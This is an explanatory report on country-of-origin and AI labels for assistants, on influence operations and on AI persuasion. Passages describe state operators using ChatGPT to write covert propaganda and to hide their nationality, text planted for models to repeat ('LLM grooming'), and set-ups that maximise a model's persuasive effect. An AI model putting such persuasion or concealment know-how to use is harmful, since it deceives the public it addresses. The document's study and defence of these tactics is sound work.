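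After the second stage, researchers should also let some participants choose between a "Chinese" assistant that had got 18 of 20 questions right and an "American" one that had got 12, with a cash bonus for every correct final answer. If many Americans picked the weaker assistant despite the bonus, their preference for a domestic product would be leading them to less accurate answers before they had read any.

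## Do origin labels help users judge answers?

A label helps people judge an assistant's answers only if it makes them doubt the wrong ones more than the right ones. Yet many label experiments show people only one kind of message and measure whether they believe it less.

People also confuse three kinds of label. An AI label marks a text as written by a program, without naming the company or country behind it. An origin label names a country. A state-media label marks an outlet as funded or controlled by a government. DeepSeek's replies could carry an AI label and an origin label, but a state-media label would be inaccurate because DeepSeek is a private company, though it must follow Chinese rules on content.

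### Labels on AI-written text

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, gave 1,601 Americans a short message, written by GPT-4o, arguing for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some readers that an expert AI model wrote it, told others that a human policy expert did, and told the rest nothing about the author. Support for the policies rose by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The labels made no significant difference to this increase, although 92 per cent of the people who saw one believed it.

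A labelling law would add an AI label where there is now none, so the relevant comparison is between the message with an AI label and the message without one. Support rose 0.1 points more with the label than without it (95 per cent confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0). The label is therefore unlikely to have cut the message's effect by more than about 18 per cent. The label's wording may have made it less damaging, because it included the compliment "expert", which a legally required label would leave out.

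Boissin, Costello and Alonso found a similar result in conversations. They had 955 people discuss a conspiracy theory or another unfounded belief they held with a language model that argued against it. People became less sure of the belief, and introducing the model as a human expert rather than an AI tool made no reliable difference.

AI labels lower people's opinion of a text. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed 3,861 British adults a news article about universal basic income, a regular payment to every citizen. For about half of them, the article ended with a notice that ChatGPT had written it. The notice lowered ratings of the article's accuracy by 0.16 on a five-point scale and made people less interested in the policy, but no less likely to support it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 experiments with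 more than 3,000 participants in which disclosing the use of AI reduced trust, whether or not people already suspected AI use. The Chinese label in Liu and colleagues' debate experiment also lowered trust but not persuasion.

None of this shows whether readers got better at telling true from false. A 2024 experiment in China tested that directly and found that an AI label made them worse. In the experiment, 433 people each rated eight posts about food safety and disease, written by GPT-4 in the style of the social network Weibo. Four were correct and four repeated rumours that scientists had debunked. A random selection carried a red notice that the text was AI-generated. The notice lowered credibility ratings for the correct posts by about 0.2 on a five-point scale and raised them for the false ones. People with a low opinion of AI marked the correct posts down most.

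The researchers suggest that people see machines as objective, which makes a false claim that sounds factual more believable, but also as cold, which makes a careful explanation less believable. They did not test this, and eight posts are too few to show that the pattern holds for health information in general. Still, the result suggests that a label that makes people more doubtful may not make them doubt the right claims.

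A disclaimer about quality can also have no effect on trust. In a German experiment, 508 people read a chat in which an invented assistant, "ChatAI", answered questions about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Half of them first read that nobody knew where its data came from and that its answers might be poor. They rated the assistant's trustworthiness and the credibility of its answers about the same as the others did. More than half of all participants failed a memory check on the information about data sources, but excluding them did not change the result. All the answers were correct, so the experiment didn't test whether the disclaimer would help readers judge wrong ones.

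### Labels on state-controlled media

State-media labels are closer to origin labels, because most of them name a country. In 2020 YouTube placed a notice under videos from the Russian broadcaster RT saying that the Russian government funded it "in whole or in part". In *State media warning labels can counteract the effects of foreign disinformation*, Nassetta and Gross (2020) tested this notice with 580 Americans in April and 1,275 in July. Some people watched an RT video without the notice, some with YouTube's notice, and some with the same words filling the video frame for ten seconds before and after the clip. A control group watched a film about birdwatching.

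In April, YouTube's notice that the Russian government funded RT was in a light grey box, and people who saw it were no more likely to know about the funding than people who did not. By July YouTube had made the box blue, and 51 per cent of viewers knew about the funding, compared with 36 per cent in April. The share reached 64 per cent when the words appeared in the video frame.

The July video accused the mainstream media of inventing stories about Russian interference. Without a notice, it lowered trust in outlets such as CNN by 5 per cent. YouTube's notice reduced the drop, and when the words appeared in the frame, trust was no different from the control group's. The viewing conditions also differed, since people who saw YouTube's notice watched on YouTube while the others watched inside the survey.

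Arnold, Reckendorf and Wintersieck (2021), in *Source alerts can reduce the harms of foreign disinformation*, studied accounts that hide their connection to a government. A week before the 2020 election, 1,483 Americans saw a misleading post that suited their party, on voter suppression for Democrats and voter fraud for Republicans. For some, a conspicuous alert beside the post identified the account as "Russian government" or "foreign government". Among Twitter users, the Russian alert reduced the probability of calling the post truthful by 23 per cent for Democrats and 8 per cent for Republicans. The alert that named no country reduced it by 26 and 17 per cent. Among Facebook users, only the Russian alert reduced it, and only for Democrats (by 19 per cent).

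Naming Russia did not reliably have any effect beyond that of the label "foreign". But the Twitter figures for Republicans are uncertain because their comparison group had only 54 people, according to Arnold and colleagues' *Experimental conditions and subjects appendix*.

These alerts were easier to see than the ones platforms used. In *State media tagging does not affect perceived tweet accuracy*, Betzer, Booth and colleagues (2025) copied Twitter's 2022 design, a line of small grey text under the account's name. They showed 16 tweets to 2,555 Americans. Six of the tweets appeared under the name of Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper that few Americans know. Three groups saw a tag on these six, which read "China state-affiliated media", "Serbia state-affiliated media" or just "State-affiliated media", depending on the group. A fourth group saw fact-check labels on the false tweets,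 and a fifth saw no labels.

The table shows how each label changed belief in the state outlet's tweets, on a four-point scale. The last column is the change for true tweets minus the change for false ones, so a positive number means people got better at telling true tweets from false ones.

| Label | False tweets | True tweets | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| China state media | +0.037 | −0.009 | −0.046 |
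| Serbia state media | +0.047 | −0.020 | −0.067 |
| State media, no country | +0.011 | −0.064 | −0.075 |
| Fact-check | −0.193 | +0.027 | +0.220 |

No change in the first three rows is distinguishable from zero. Americans had a far worse opinion of China than of Serbia, yet neither country's tag had a detectable effect. Only the fact-check label helped. Someone had already checked the claim it was attached to, and no label on an assistant can match that because nobody can check every private conversation.

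Most people missed the tags. Only 15 to 31 per cent correctly recalled the kind of tag they had seen, compared with 52 per cent for the fact-check label. The strong warning about ChatGPT's partisan bias cut the influence of its messages by about 28 per cent. If a label had the same effect on people who noticed it, but only 15 to 31 per cent did, it would cut average influence by 4 to 9 per cent.

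Some people also misread the tags. A third of the participants said they had at least moderate trust in state-affiliated media, and the China and Serbia tags made false tweets about 0.12 points more believable to them. Betzer and colleagues had not planned this analysis, but it is plausible that someone used to a respected public broadcaster would take "state media" as a recommendation.

Studies of the platforms themselves agree that a label's effect depends on whether readers notice it and what they think of the country. *Countering State-Controlled Media Propaganda Through Labeling* (Moravec, Collis and Wolczynski, 2024) combined two experiments with Facebook data and found that labels reduced engagement with posts when users noticed the labels and disliked the country. For a country that people like, such as Canada, a label may even increase engagement. On YouTube, *Look who's watching*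 (Bradshaw, Elswah and Perini, 2021) found that labels did not change how many likes state-backed channels received, except for RT, which received fewer. Critical comments under RT's videos also became about 30 per cent less likely, perhaps because the label made some critics feel they no longer needed to point out who was behind the channel.

### Labels that name only a country

The closest large test of country labels outside the laboratory involves people's social media accounts rather than AI assistants. In November 2025, X began to show on each profile the country or region the account seemed to operate from. Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026), in *Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X*, followed 8,200 accounts that claimed to be in the United States and were interested in US politics. The new label contradicted that claim for half of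 them.

After the change, those accounts posted 13.1 per cent less than the others, relative to their earlier activity, but average reposts and replies per post stayed about the same. The label seems to have affected the people running the accounts but not their readers, which is unsurprising because readers had to open the profile to see it. Users would probably be no more likely to see a label on an assistant's "about" page.

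Country labels can also be wrong or provoke hostility. Broadband Breakfast's *X's New Feature Raises Questions About Foreign Origins of U.S. Political Accounts* explains that a VPN can disguise an account's location, and that users in some countries can show a region instead of a country. Fortune (2025) reports that some users wrongly accused Americans of running foreign accounts, in several cases using fake screenshots. Chuai and colleagues cite research on Weibo, where showing users' locations led to more replies insulting people for the region they came from.

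### What the rules ask for

Most labelling rules only require companies to disclose that something is AI. Gluck and Fryc (2026) compare American bills in *Common Chatbot Provisions* and describe the usual transparency rule as telling users that they are dealing with an AI system and not a human. Utah, California, Colorado and Maine have passed or amended such laws, according to MultiState's *State AI Chatbot Regulation Tackles Disclosure and Safety in 2026*. In June 2026, the US House passed a package that would make chatbots tell children they are talking to an AI system (Steptoe, *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker*, 2026).

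U.S. Senator Brian Schatz's bill, the *AI Labeling Act of 2026* (2026), would require companies to embed data in AI-made content that identifies the system, its version, and when it created the content, but not the system's country of origin. Someone could look up where the system comes from, but only if its developer has published what it is built on.

The EU's AI Act requires companies to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and to mark generated content so that software can detect it. China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, require a visible label on AI-made content and a hidden label, stored in the file's metadata, that includes the service provider's name or code.

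| Rule | What users must learn | Identifies the system or company | States a country |
|---|---|---|---|
| State chatbot laws in the US | They are talking to AI | No | No |
| AI Labeling Act of 2026 (bill) | Content is AI-made, or a chatbot is AI | System and version, in embedded data | No |
| EU AI Act | They are talking to AI, or an image or recording is a deepfake | No | No |
| China's labelling measures | Content is AI-made | Provider's name or code, in metadata | No |

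Lawmakers concerned about origin have favored purchasing restrictions over labels. The *No Adversarial AI Act* would restrict purchases by US federal agencies. Settra (2026), in *The Framework Newsletter*, describes a Florida bill that would bar state and local agencies from using AI tools made in China. Such rules can keep a product out of government offices, but they don't give the public any information about the assistants on their phones.

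The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, which members of the House introduced in March 2026, is closer to a risk label. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, it would require developers of certain large models to publish how they train and evaluate them and what the models' limitations and risks are. Those disclosures could include the subjects a model avoids, whatever country it comes from.

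### Products built on another country's model

A law requiring country labels would have to define origin. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, released R1 1776, a version of the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 that it had trained further to answer questions the original avoided. Perplexity said its experts had identified about 300 subjects that the Chinese government censors, and that it had trained the model on 40,000 prompts about them.

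A "Made in China" label on R1 1776 would be accurate for most of what the model can do, since DeepSeek did most of the training. But it would mislead a user who wanted to know whether the model will discuss Tiananmen, because Perplexity retrained it to discuss such topics. A "Made in America" label would be a better guide to that, but it would credit Perplexity with mathematical ability that came from DeepSeek's training.

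Customs authorities often assign goods assembled from foreign parts to the country where they last underwent a substantial change. This rule works for a shirt sewn from imported cloth, but it would make an AI model's origin depend on the question, because further training can change a model substantially on one subject and hardly at all on another.

Companies may also not disclose a model's origin. In March 2026 the American company Cursor launched Composer 2, a programming model, without mentioning that it was built from Kimi K2.5, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor acknowledged this after a user found evidence. The omission probably made little difference to the quality of the code, but it shows that users can know a company's nationality without knowing where its model came from.

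National brands have the same ambiguity. AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, develops the SEA-LION models for Southeast Asian languages. Some versions build on Google's Gemma and others on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. A Singaporean who chose SEA-LION because they preferred domestic AI could get a model with an American or a Chinese base, and a "Singapore" label would not show which.

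### Naming the country or naming the risk

A bare label might read "Made in China", while one that names the risks might read "Often declines questions about Chinese politics. Stores your data in China. About as accurate as leading American models in mathematics."

The bare label is short enough to read at a glance, which matters a lot if most people miss labels. Unlike a test result, it stays true when the company replaces the model, and it covers models that nobody has tested yet.

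The main weakness of an origin label is that readers have to work out for themselves what it means, which may be why the Chinese label in the debate experiment did not weaken the assistant's arguments. The Facebook research suggests that when country labels do have an effect, it depends on how people feel about the country, so the same label would make one user too suspicious and another too trusting.

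Labelling only some products could also mislead people about the rest. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an "implied truth effect", in which warnings on some items make the others seem more credible, even after researchers explain the labelling policy. If only Chinese assistants carried a label, users might trust an American product built on a Chinese model more than they would without labels. Betzer and colleagues looked for this effect with state-media tags and did not find it, possibly because so few people noticed the tags.

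A label that names the risk tells users what to doubt, which seems to be why the partisan warnings about ChatGPT worked. Such a label can also apply to assistants from any country, and could mention that American models answer more favourably to Beijing when asked in Chinese. Someone worried only about their data could ignore the line on politics, and someone who asks only about code could ignore the lines on both politics and data.

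However, labels can also mislead people, as those warnings did when ChatGPT was defending the economists' view. Rival companies and hostile governments would have strong reasons to write alarming labels for their competitors, so an independent body would have to do the testing. CAISI has relevant results but is hardly neutral. Chinese developers would struggle to publish tests of their own models, because a list of the subjects they filter would itself be politically sensitive.

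The tests would also have to cover the product people use, in the language they use. One accuracy figure for each subject would hide differences between languages and between an app and a downloaded copy of the model, but a full account would be too long to read. The German disclaimer suggests that even a brief warning can leave people's judgments unchanged.

Showing the warning only when it applies might be a more promising design. *Adapting Security Warnings to Counter Online Disinformation* (2021) reports a laboratory study in which users routinely ignored warnings placed beside content but noticed ones that interrupted them, and responded by looking for other sources. An assistant's interface could likewise interrupt users who ask about a protest in China, telling them that the model often leaves things out on this subject and linking to other sources.

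The user in the earlier example, who asked 80 tax questions and 20 political ones, would then check the answers that contain most of the errors. The prompt would have to appear rarely, or he would learn to click past it, and the software would have to recognise political questions reliably. The company that runs the interface would also have to be willing to tell users where its product is weak, which is easier for an American firm hosting a Chinese model than for the model's maker.

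## Does knowing an assistant's origin protect people against influence operations?

An influence operation is a covert or deceptive campaign, often by a state, to change a population's opinions. Knowing an assistant's origin helps against such a campaign only if the state behind it works through its own country's assistants. But a state can use any country's model to write posts for fake social media accounts, or fill the web with text that other countries' assistants repeat.

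### A government's own assistants

China's rules require companies to restrict what their assistants say, and Pan and Xu describe these rules as an extension of the country's wider system of censorship. Users abroad may notice the restrictions in DeepSeek, because many people know it is Chinese, but they are much less likely to notice them in an American product whose maker doesn't disclose that it runs on a Chinese model.

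China's rules are public and aim mainly at people in China, so a slanted answer to a foreigner isn't necessarily part of an influence operation. It would be if the government secretly had a company argue its case to users abroad. Knowing the assistant's origin would then give those users only partial protection. In Liu and colleagues' debate experiment, a Chinese label did not make an assistant's arguments detectably less persuasive. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, ChatGPT kept about 72 per cent of its persuasive effect even after the strongest warning, which told people that it leaned against their own party. Knowing the origin probably protects people better when it stops them from asking the assistant about politics at all.

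### Fake accounts and any country's model

In October 2025, a ChatGPT user whom OpenAI links to Chinese law enforcement asked for help discrediting Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, who had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes the user's plan, which included sending complaints to Japanese politicians from fake email accounts posing as foreign residents. ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without its help. Other reports from this user described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, and Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen running on the operators' own machines.

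Someone in Japan who came across one of the campaign's cartoons would have seen a complaint about American tariffs posted by an unknown account. Knowing which country makes which assistant would not have helped them, since they were not using an assistant.

Operators also use American models to address Americans. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China. One group posed as Americans from various backgrounds and wrote comments saying that data centres were raising household electricity bills. OpenAI thinks the people running this group worked for a private Chinese company with provincial governments as clients. Labelling the comments with the model's country of origin would have shown readers "United States", even though the operators were probably in China.

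Russian operators created a fake institution. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that they promoted the "International Burke Institute", supposedly an expert community in Israel, whose "sovereignty index" presented Russia favorably. They told ChatGPT to remove any linguistic clues that they were Russian. OpenAI checked 36 of the institute's articles and found that 34 were copied from other publications, and some of the copies named the wrong author.

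The more readily people dismiss foreign sources, the more an influence campaign gains by posing as domestic or neutral.

Most of these campaigns reached few people. The videos attacking Takaichi had at most four views each, and the most popular cartoon that OpenAI found on the art site Pixiv had 108. The posts about data centres also drew almost no response. The Russian institute's social media posts did little better, though the operators' Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. Another Russian network, Rybar, has about 1.4 million subscribers on its main channel. Some of the posts it wrote with ChatGPT got tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch got almost none. OpenAI concluded that an account's popularity mattered more than the use of AI.

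These reports cover only operations that used OpenAI's products and got caught. OpenAI can't see what an operator does with a downloaded model on a private computer, so the cases are better evidence of how operators work than of how often they succeed.

### Text planted for assistants to repeat

Developers train models on text from the web, and many assistants also search the web to answer questions. A government that publishes enough text online could therefore influence an assistant it does not control.

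Many researchers suspect that the Pravda network, a group of hundreds of websites that republish pro-Kremlin stories, was built to influence AI models. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that the network has targeted more than eighty countries and regions and relies heavily on machine translation. It published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026). Meduza (2025) reports that the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, argued in February 2025 that the network's main target was probably AI models, not human readers. Researchers call this kind of targeting "LLM grooming", after the large language models that power assistants.

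A user whose question brings up one of these stories sees only an answer from ChatGPT or Copilot. The label "American" would be accurate, and it would reassure people who trust American products.

Researchers disagree about how often chatbots repeat the network's false claims. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten leading chatbots did so in 33 per cent of their answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* describes a test the following month that found a much lower rate. The researchers asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 English questions based on Kremlin claims, from both Britain and Switzerland, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5 per cent) supported the false claim, 14 of them from Gemini. Thirty-four answers (8 per cent) cited Pravda sites, but only four of these did so to support the claim.

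The choice of questions cannot explain most of the gap. Five of the 13 questions came from NewsGuard's audit and produced 160 of the answers. Even if all 21 bad answers had been among those, the rate for these questions would have been only 13 per cent. NewsGuard tested more chatbots, and its critics say it also counted answers that mentioned a false claim only to flag it as disinformation. It did not publish all its questions or its scoring rules, so outsiders can't check how much each of these differences matters.

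The lower figure is more credible for ordinary users, and may still be too high, because the researchers chose questions likely to bring up Kremlin stories. But they tested only in English, and the network translates its stories into many languages, some of which have fewer reliable news sources for an assistant to find.

The researchers also see little evidence of deliberate grooming, but this conclusion is less secure. All 34 citations of Pravda sites appeared in answers to narrow questions, such as ones about supposed biological laboratories in Armenia, and none in answers about widely debunked claims. The researchers attribute this to "data voids", subjects on which little reliable information exists. But successful planting would produce the same pattern, because anyone planting a false story would do best to choose a subject that nobody else has written about. The researchers also mention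 that someone may create a data void on purpose. Their test does show that planted text rarely displaces well-known facts.

Narrow questions may also be more common than they seem. Someone who has just seen a rumour on social media about a laboratory in Armenia might well ask an assistant about that exact rumour.

Openly state-owned media may be a larger source of influence than secret networks. Carragher (2026), in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, found that AI systems cite a country's state-controlled outlets more often when people ask in that country's language (16.7 per cent against 6.0). According to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, outlets whose governments control what they publish grew from 39 per cent of state-media pages on the English-language web in 2013 to 93 per cent in 2025, so independent public broadcasters now account for very few of those pages.

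Waight and colleagues suggest that such text spreads partly because state-owned outlets often keep their articles free, while other publishers increasingly restrict access to theirs. The researchers think governments have so far influenced assistants mostly by accident, but worry that some will start to do it deliberately. They compare the process to laundering, because an assistant repeats the state's claims without attributing them to the state. Users of an American assistant lack the cue that lets readers of a state newspaper take its owner into account.

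### How far a conversation can move people

An early experiment on AI-written propaganda used articles instead of conversations. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein and colleagues showed Americans either real articles from covert foreign campaigns or articles on the same subjects by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. About 24 per cent of people who read no article agreed with the propaganda's main claim, compared with 47 per cent of those who read the real propaganda and 44 per cent of those who read GPT-3's version. AI could therefore make propaganda cheaper to produce while keeping it about as persuasive.

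Later work on ordinary political messages supports this. *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* (Walsh, 2025) describes three surveys in which messages by AI and by people had about equally small persuasive effects on readers who did not know who had written them. In separate experiments, people were more open to arguments against their own views when they thought an AI had written them, partly because they believed that AI has no wish to persuade, a belief that influence operators could exploit.

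Conversations persuade more than articles do. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models. GPT-4o shifted people's views 41 per cent more in conversation than with a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 shifted them 52 per cent more. A month after the GPT-4o conversations, 36 to 42 per cent of the change remained.

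The researchers tried eight ways of instructing the models. Telling them to use facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for simply telling them to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one point.

Models that made more claims were also less accurate. When told to use information, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62 per cent of them were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than ten, and 78 per cent were accurate. However, the false claims do not seem to be why people were persuaded, since instructing one model to invent information made it less accurate but no more persuasive. A state could therefore persuade people with selected true facts that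 would pass a fact-check.

The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points on average, and 26.5 points if they began by disagreeing. A state would not need a leading model to get much of this effect. A small open-weight model moved people about six points by itself. When a second model picked the most persuasive of at least a dozen possible replies each time, it moved them about nine points, as much as unmodified GPT-4o.

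In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested how talking to an AI assistant affected voting intentions before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Each participant's assistant argued for one of two candidates. The table shows how many more people said they would vote for a candidate when their assistant argued for that candidate instead of the rival.

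| Election | Candidate | Difference in support (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | Kamala Harris | 3.1 |
| | Donald Trump | 2.2 |
| Canada, 2025 | Mark Carney | 8.4 |
| | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 |
| Poland, 2025 | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 |
| | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 |

These figures compare two groups that the assistants pushed in opposite directions, so a campaign for one candidate would have a smaller effect. Support for Harris rose by 2.1 points among people whose assistant argued for her, and the equivalent rise for Carney was 5.0. Support for Poilievre rose by 7.2 points when the assistant arguing for him could use facts and by 2.5 when it could not. Assistants that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

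Real campaigns would probably have smaller effects. The participants in Lin and colleagues' study were volunteers who knew that the assistant would try to persuade them, and the conversations in Hackenburg and colleagues' study lasted nine minutes on average. Few people would choose to argue about politics with a machine for that long. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) note in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* that most such experiments measure only short-term changes in attitude. Average effects also don't show that some people resist. In transcripts of conversations about conspiracy theories, some participants dismissed the chatbot as naive or gullible.

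The experiments suggest that the most dangerous of the three kinds of operation would be a popular assistant that its government had secretly tuned to persuade, because it would hold conversations with many people. There is no well-documented case of this. It is also the kind of operation in which users are most likely to know the assistant's country. Fake accounts mostly publish short posts, which persuade less than conversations do, and few people read them. Planted text reaches people who trust the assistant, but only on some subjects, and the assistant isn't tuned to persuade them.

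### Two ways to be wrong

A general distrust of foreign assistants makes users less likely to accept a hostile government's argument, at the price of rejecting more true answers.

In the test of Kremlin claims, a user who rejected all 416 answers would have avoided 21 that supported a false claim but lost 395 that did not, or about 19 for each bad one. The questions were chosen to provoke bad answers, so with everyday questions the user would lose far more for each bad answer avoided. Rejecting everything could still be worthwhile if the bad answers did enough harm, for example by changing votes just before an election. But that is a reason for caution about a few subjects at certain times rather than about an assistant as a whole.

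Rejecting foreign assistants' answers does the most harm to people whose own news is censored. A British user who distrusts DeepSeek's account of a protest can read about it in many newspapers, but someone in China who distrusts ChatGPT's account may have no other source that covers it. Rulers can take advantage of this by calling outside information foreign meddling, so that they don't have to disprove it.

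Some operations that OpenAI exposed used this tactic. An account linked to the campaign against Takaichi accused the Chinese dissident Li Ying and the human-rights group Safeguard Defenders of being foreign spies. Another set of accounts falsely claimed that hackers had exposed their ChatGPT data. OpenAI found no sign that the story spread, but a user who believed it would have had a reason to distrust and avoid a foreign assistant that discusses subjects China censors.

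Democracies face a version of the same problem. The Chinese accounts that complained about data centres linked to genuine news stories, and OpenAI acknowledges that public concern about energy prices is real. OpenAI also depends on data centres, so it benefits if people associate the complaint with China. The operation does not show that the claim about electricity bills is false, because a claim's truth does not depend on the nationality of the people repeating it.

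Exaggerating the threat can also do harm. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* cites research showing that alarm about disinformation can lower trust in reliable news and increase support for repressive policies. It also notes that Kremlin campaigns often overstate their own influence, partly to justify their budgets.

### Defences that do not depend on origin

Comparing assistants from different countries can expose censorship, but it works less well against planted text, since assistants everywhere search the same web. In the test of Kremlin claims, several chatbots supported the same false claims in answer to the same questions, so their agreement was weak evidence that a claim was true. But Gemini supported the false claim in 13.5 per cent of its answers and the other three chatbots in about 2 per cent of theirs, so a second opinion would often have revealed a disagreement. Asking Gemini again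 would sometimes have done so too, because its verdicts on the same question differed 17 per cent of the time. The test doesn't show how many users would make these checks.

Asking an assistant the same question in two languages can reveal a slant from state media, but this check may stop working. Waight and colleagues point out that companies could make the answers match by translating questions behind the scenes. The slant might remain, and users would lose a way to notice it.

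Checking an assistant's sources protects only people who can recognise a bad one, and assistants do little to help users do that. Of the 30 answers that cited a Pravda site without using it to support the false claim, only one called the site a source of disinformation. About a third presented it as one side of "conflicting reports". A user who turned to Wikipedia might find the network cited there too. The Russian institute's website would also have been hard to recognise as a bad source, because most of the articles that OpenAI checked were genuine research published under a false identity.

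Checking claims is even harder in a conversation. The most persuasive set-ups in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and nearly 30 per cent of them were inaccurate. A user would have to look up all 22 to find the six or seven that were wrong, and the accurate ones might still give a one-sided picture.

Developers can remove propaganda from a model's training data. The makers of TildeOpen, a model for European languages, excluded websites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, and filtered Russian-language text on certain topics more strictly. They argue that Russian law suppresses opposing views on these topics, so most of what remains repeats the state's position. But such a filter can also discard independent writing in Russian. Blocking known sites misses copies on other sites, which made up most of the Chinese state-scripted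 text that Waight and colleagues found in training data.

Audits can find these problems in assistants from any country. The dispute over the Pravda network shows that auditors need to publish their questions and scoring rules. Otherwise, an alarming figure can circulate for months without anyone able to check it. The questions also need to reflect what people really ask, which only the AI companies know. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* suggests that companies publish summaries of how people use their assistants, and that search engines warn users when a subject has few reliable sources. Such warnings would depend on the subject, not the assistant's country.

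Social media platforms and AI companies can see things that readers can't, such as when an account was created and which accounts act together. The Chinese user who planned the campaign against Takaichi reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of its accounts within days. Few people saw the posts, perhaps because of the removals or because the posts were too dull to spread, and the evidence doesn't show which. ChatGPT's refusal did not stop the campaign, but the user also edited progress reports with ChatGPT, which gave OpenAI much of its evidence. If operators move entirely to models on their own machines, AI companies will lose that evidence, and platforms will have to rely on how the accounts behave.
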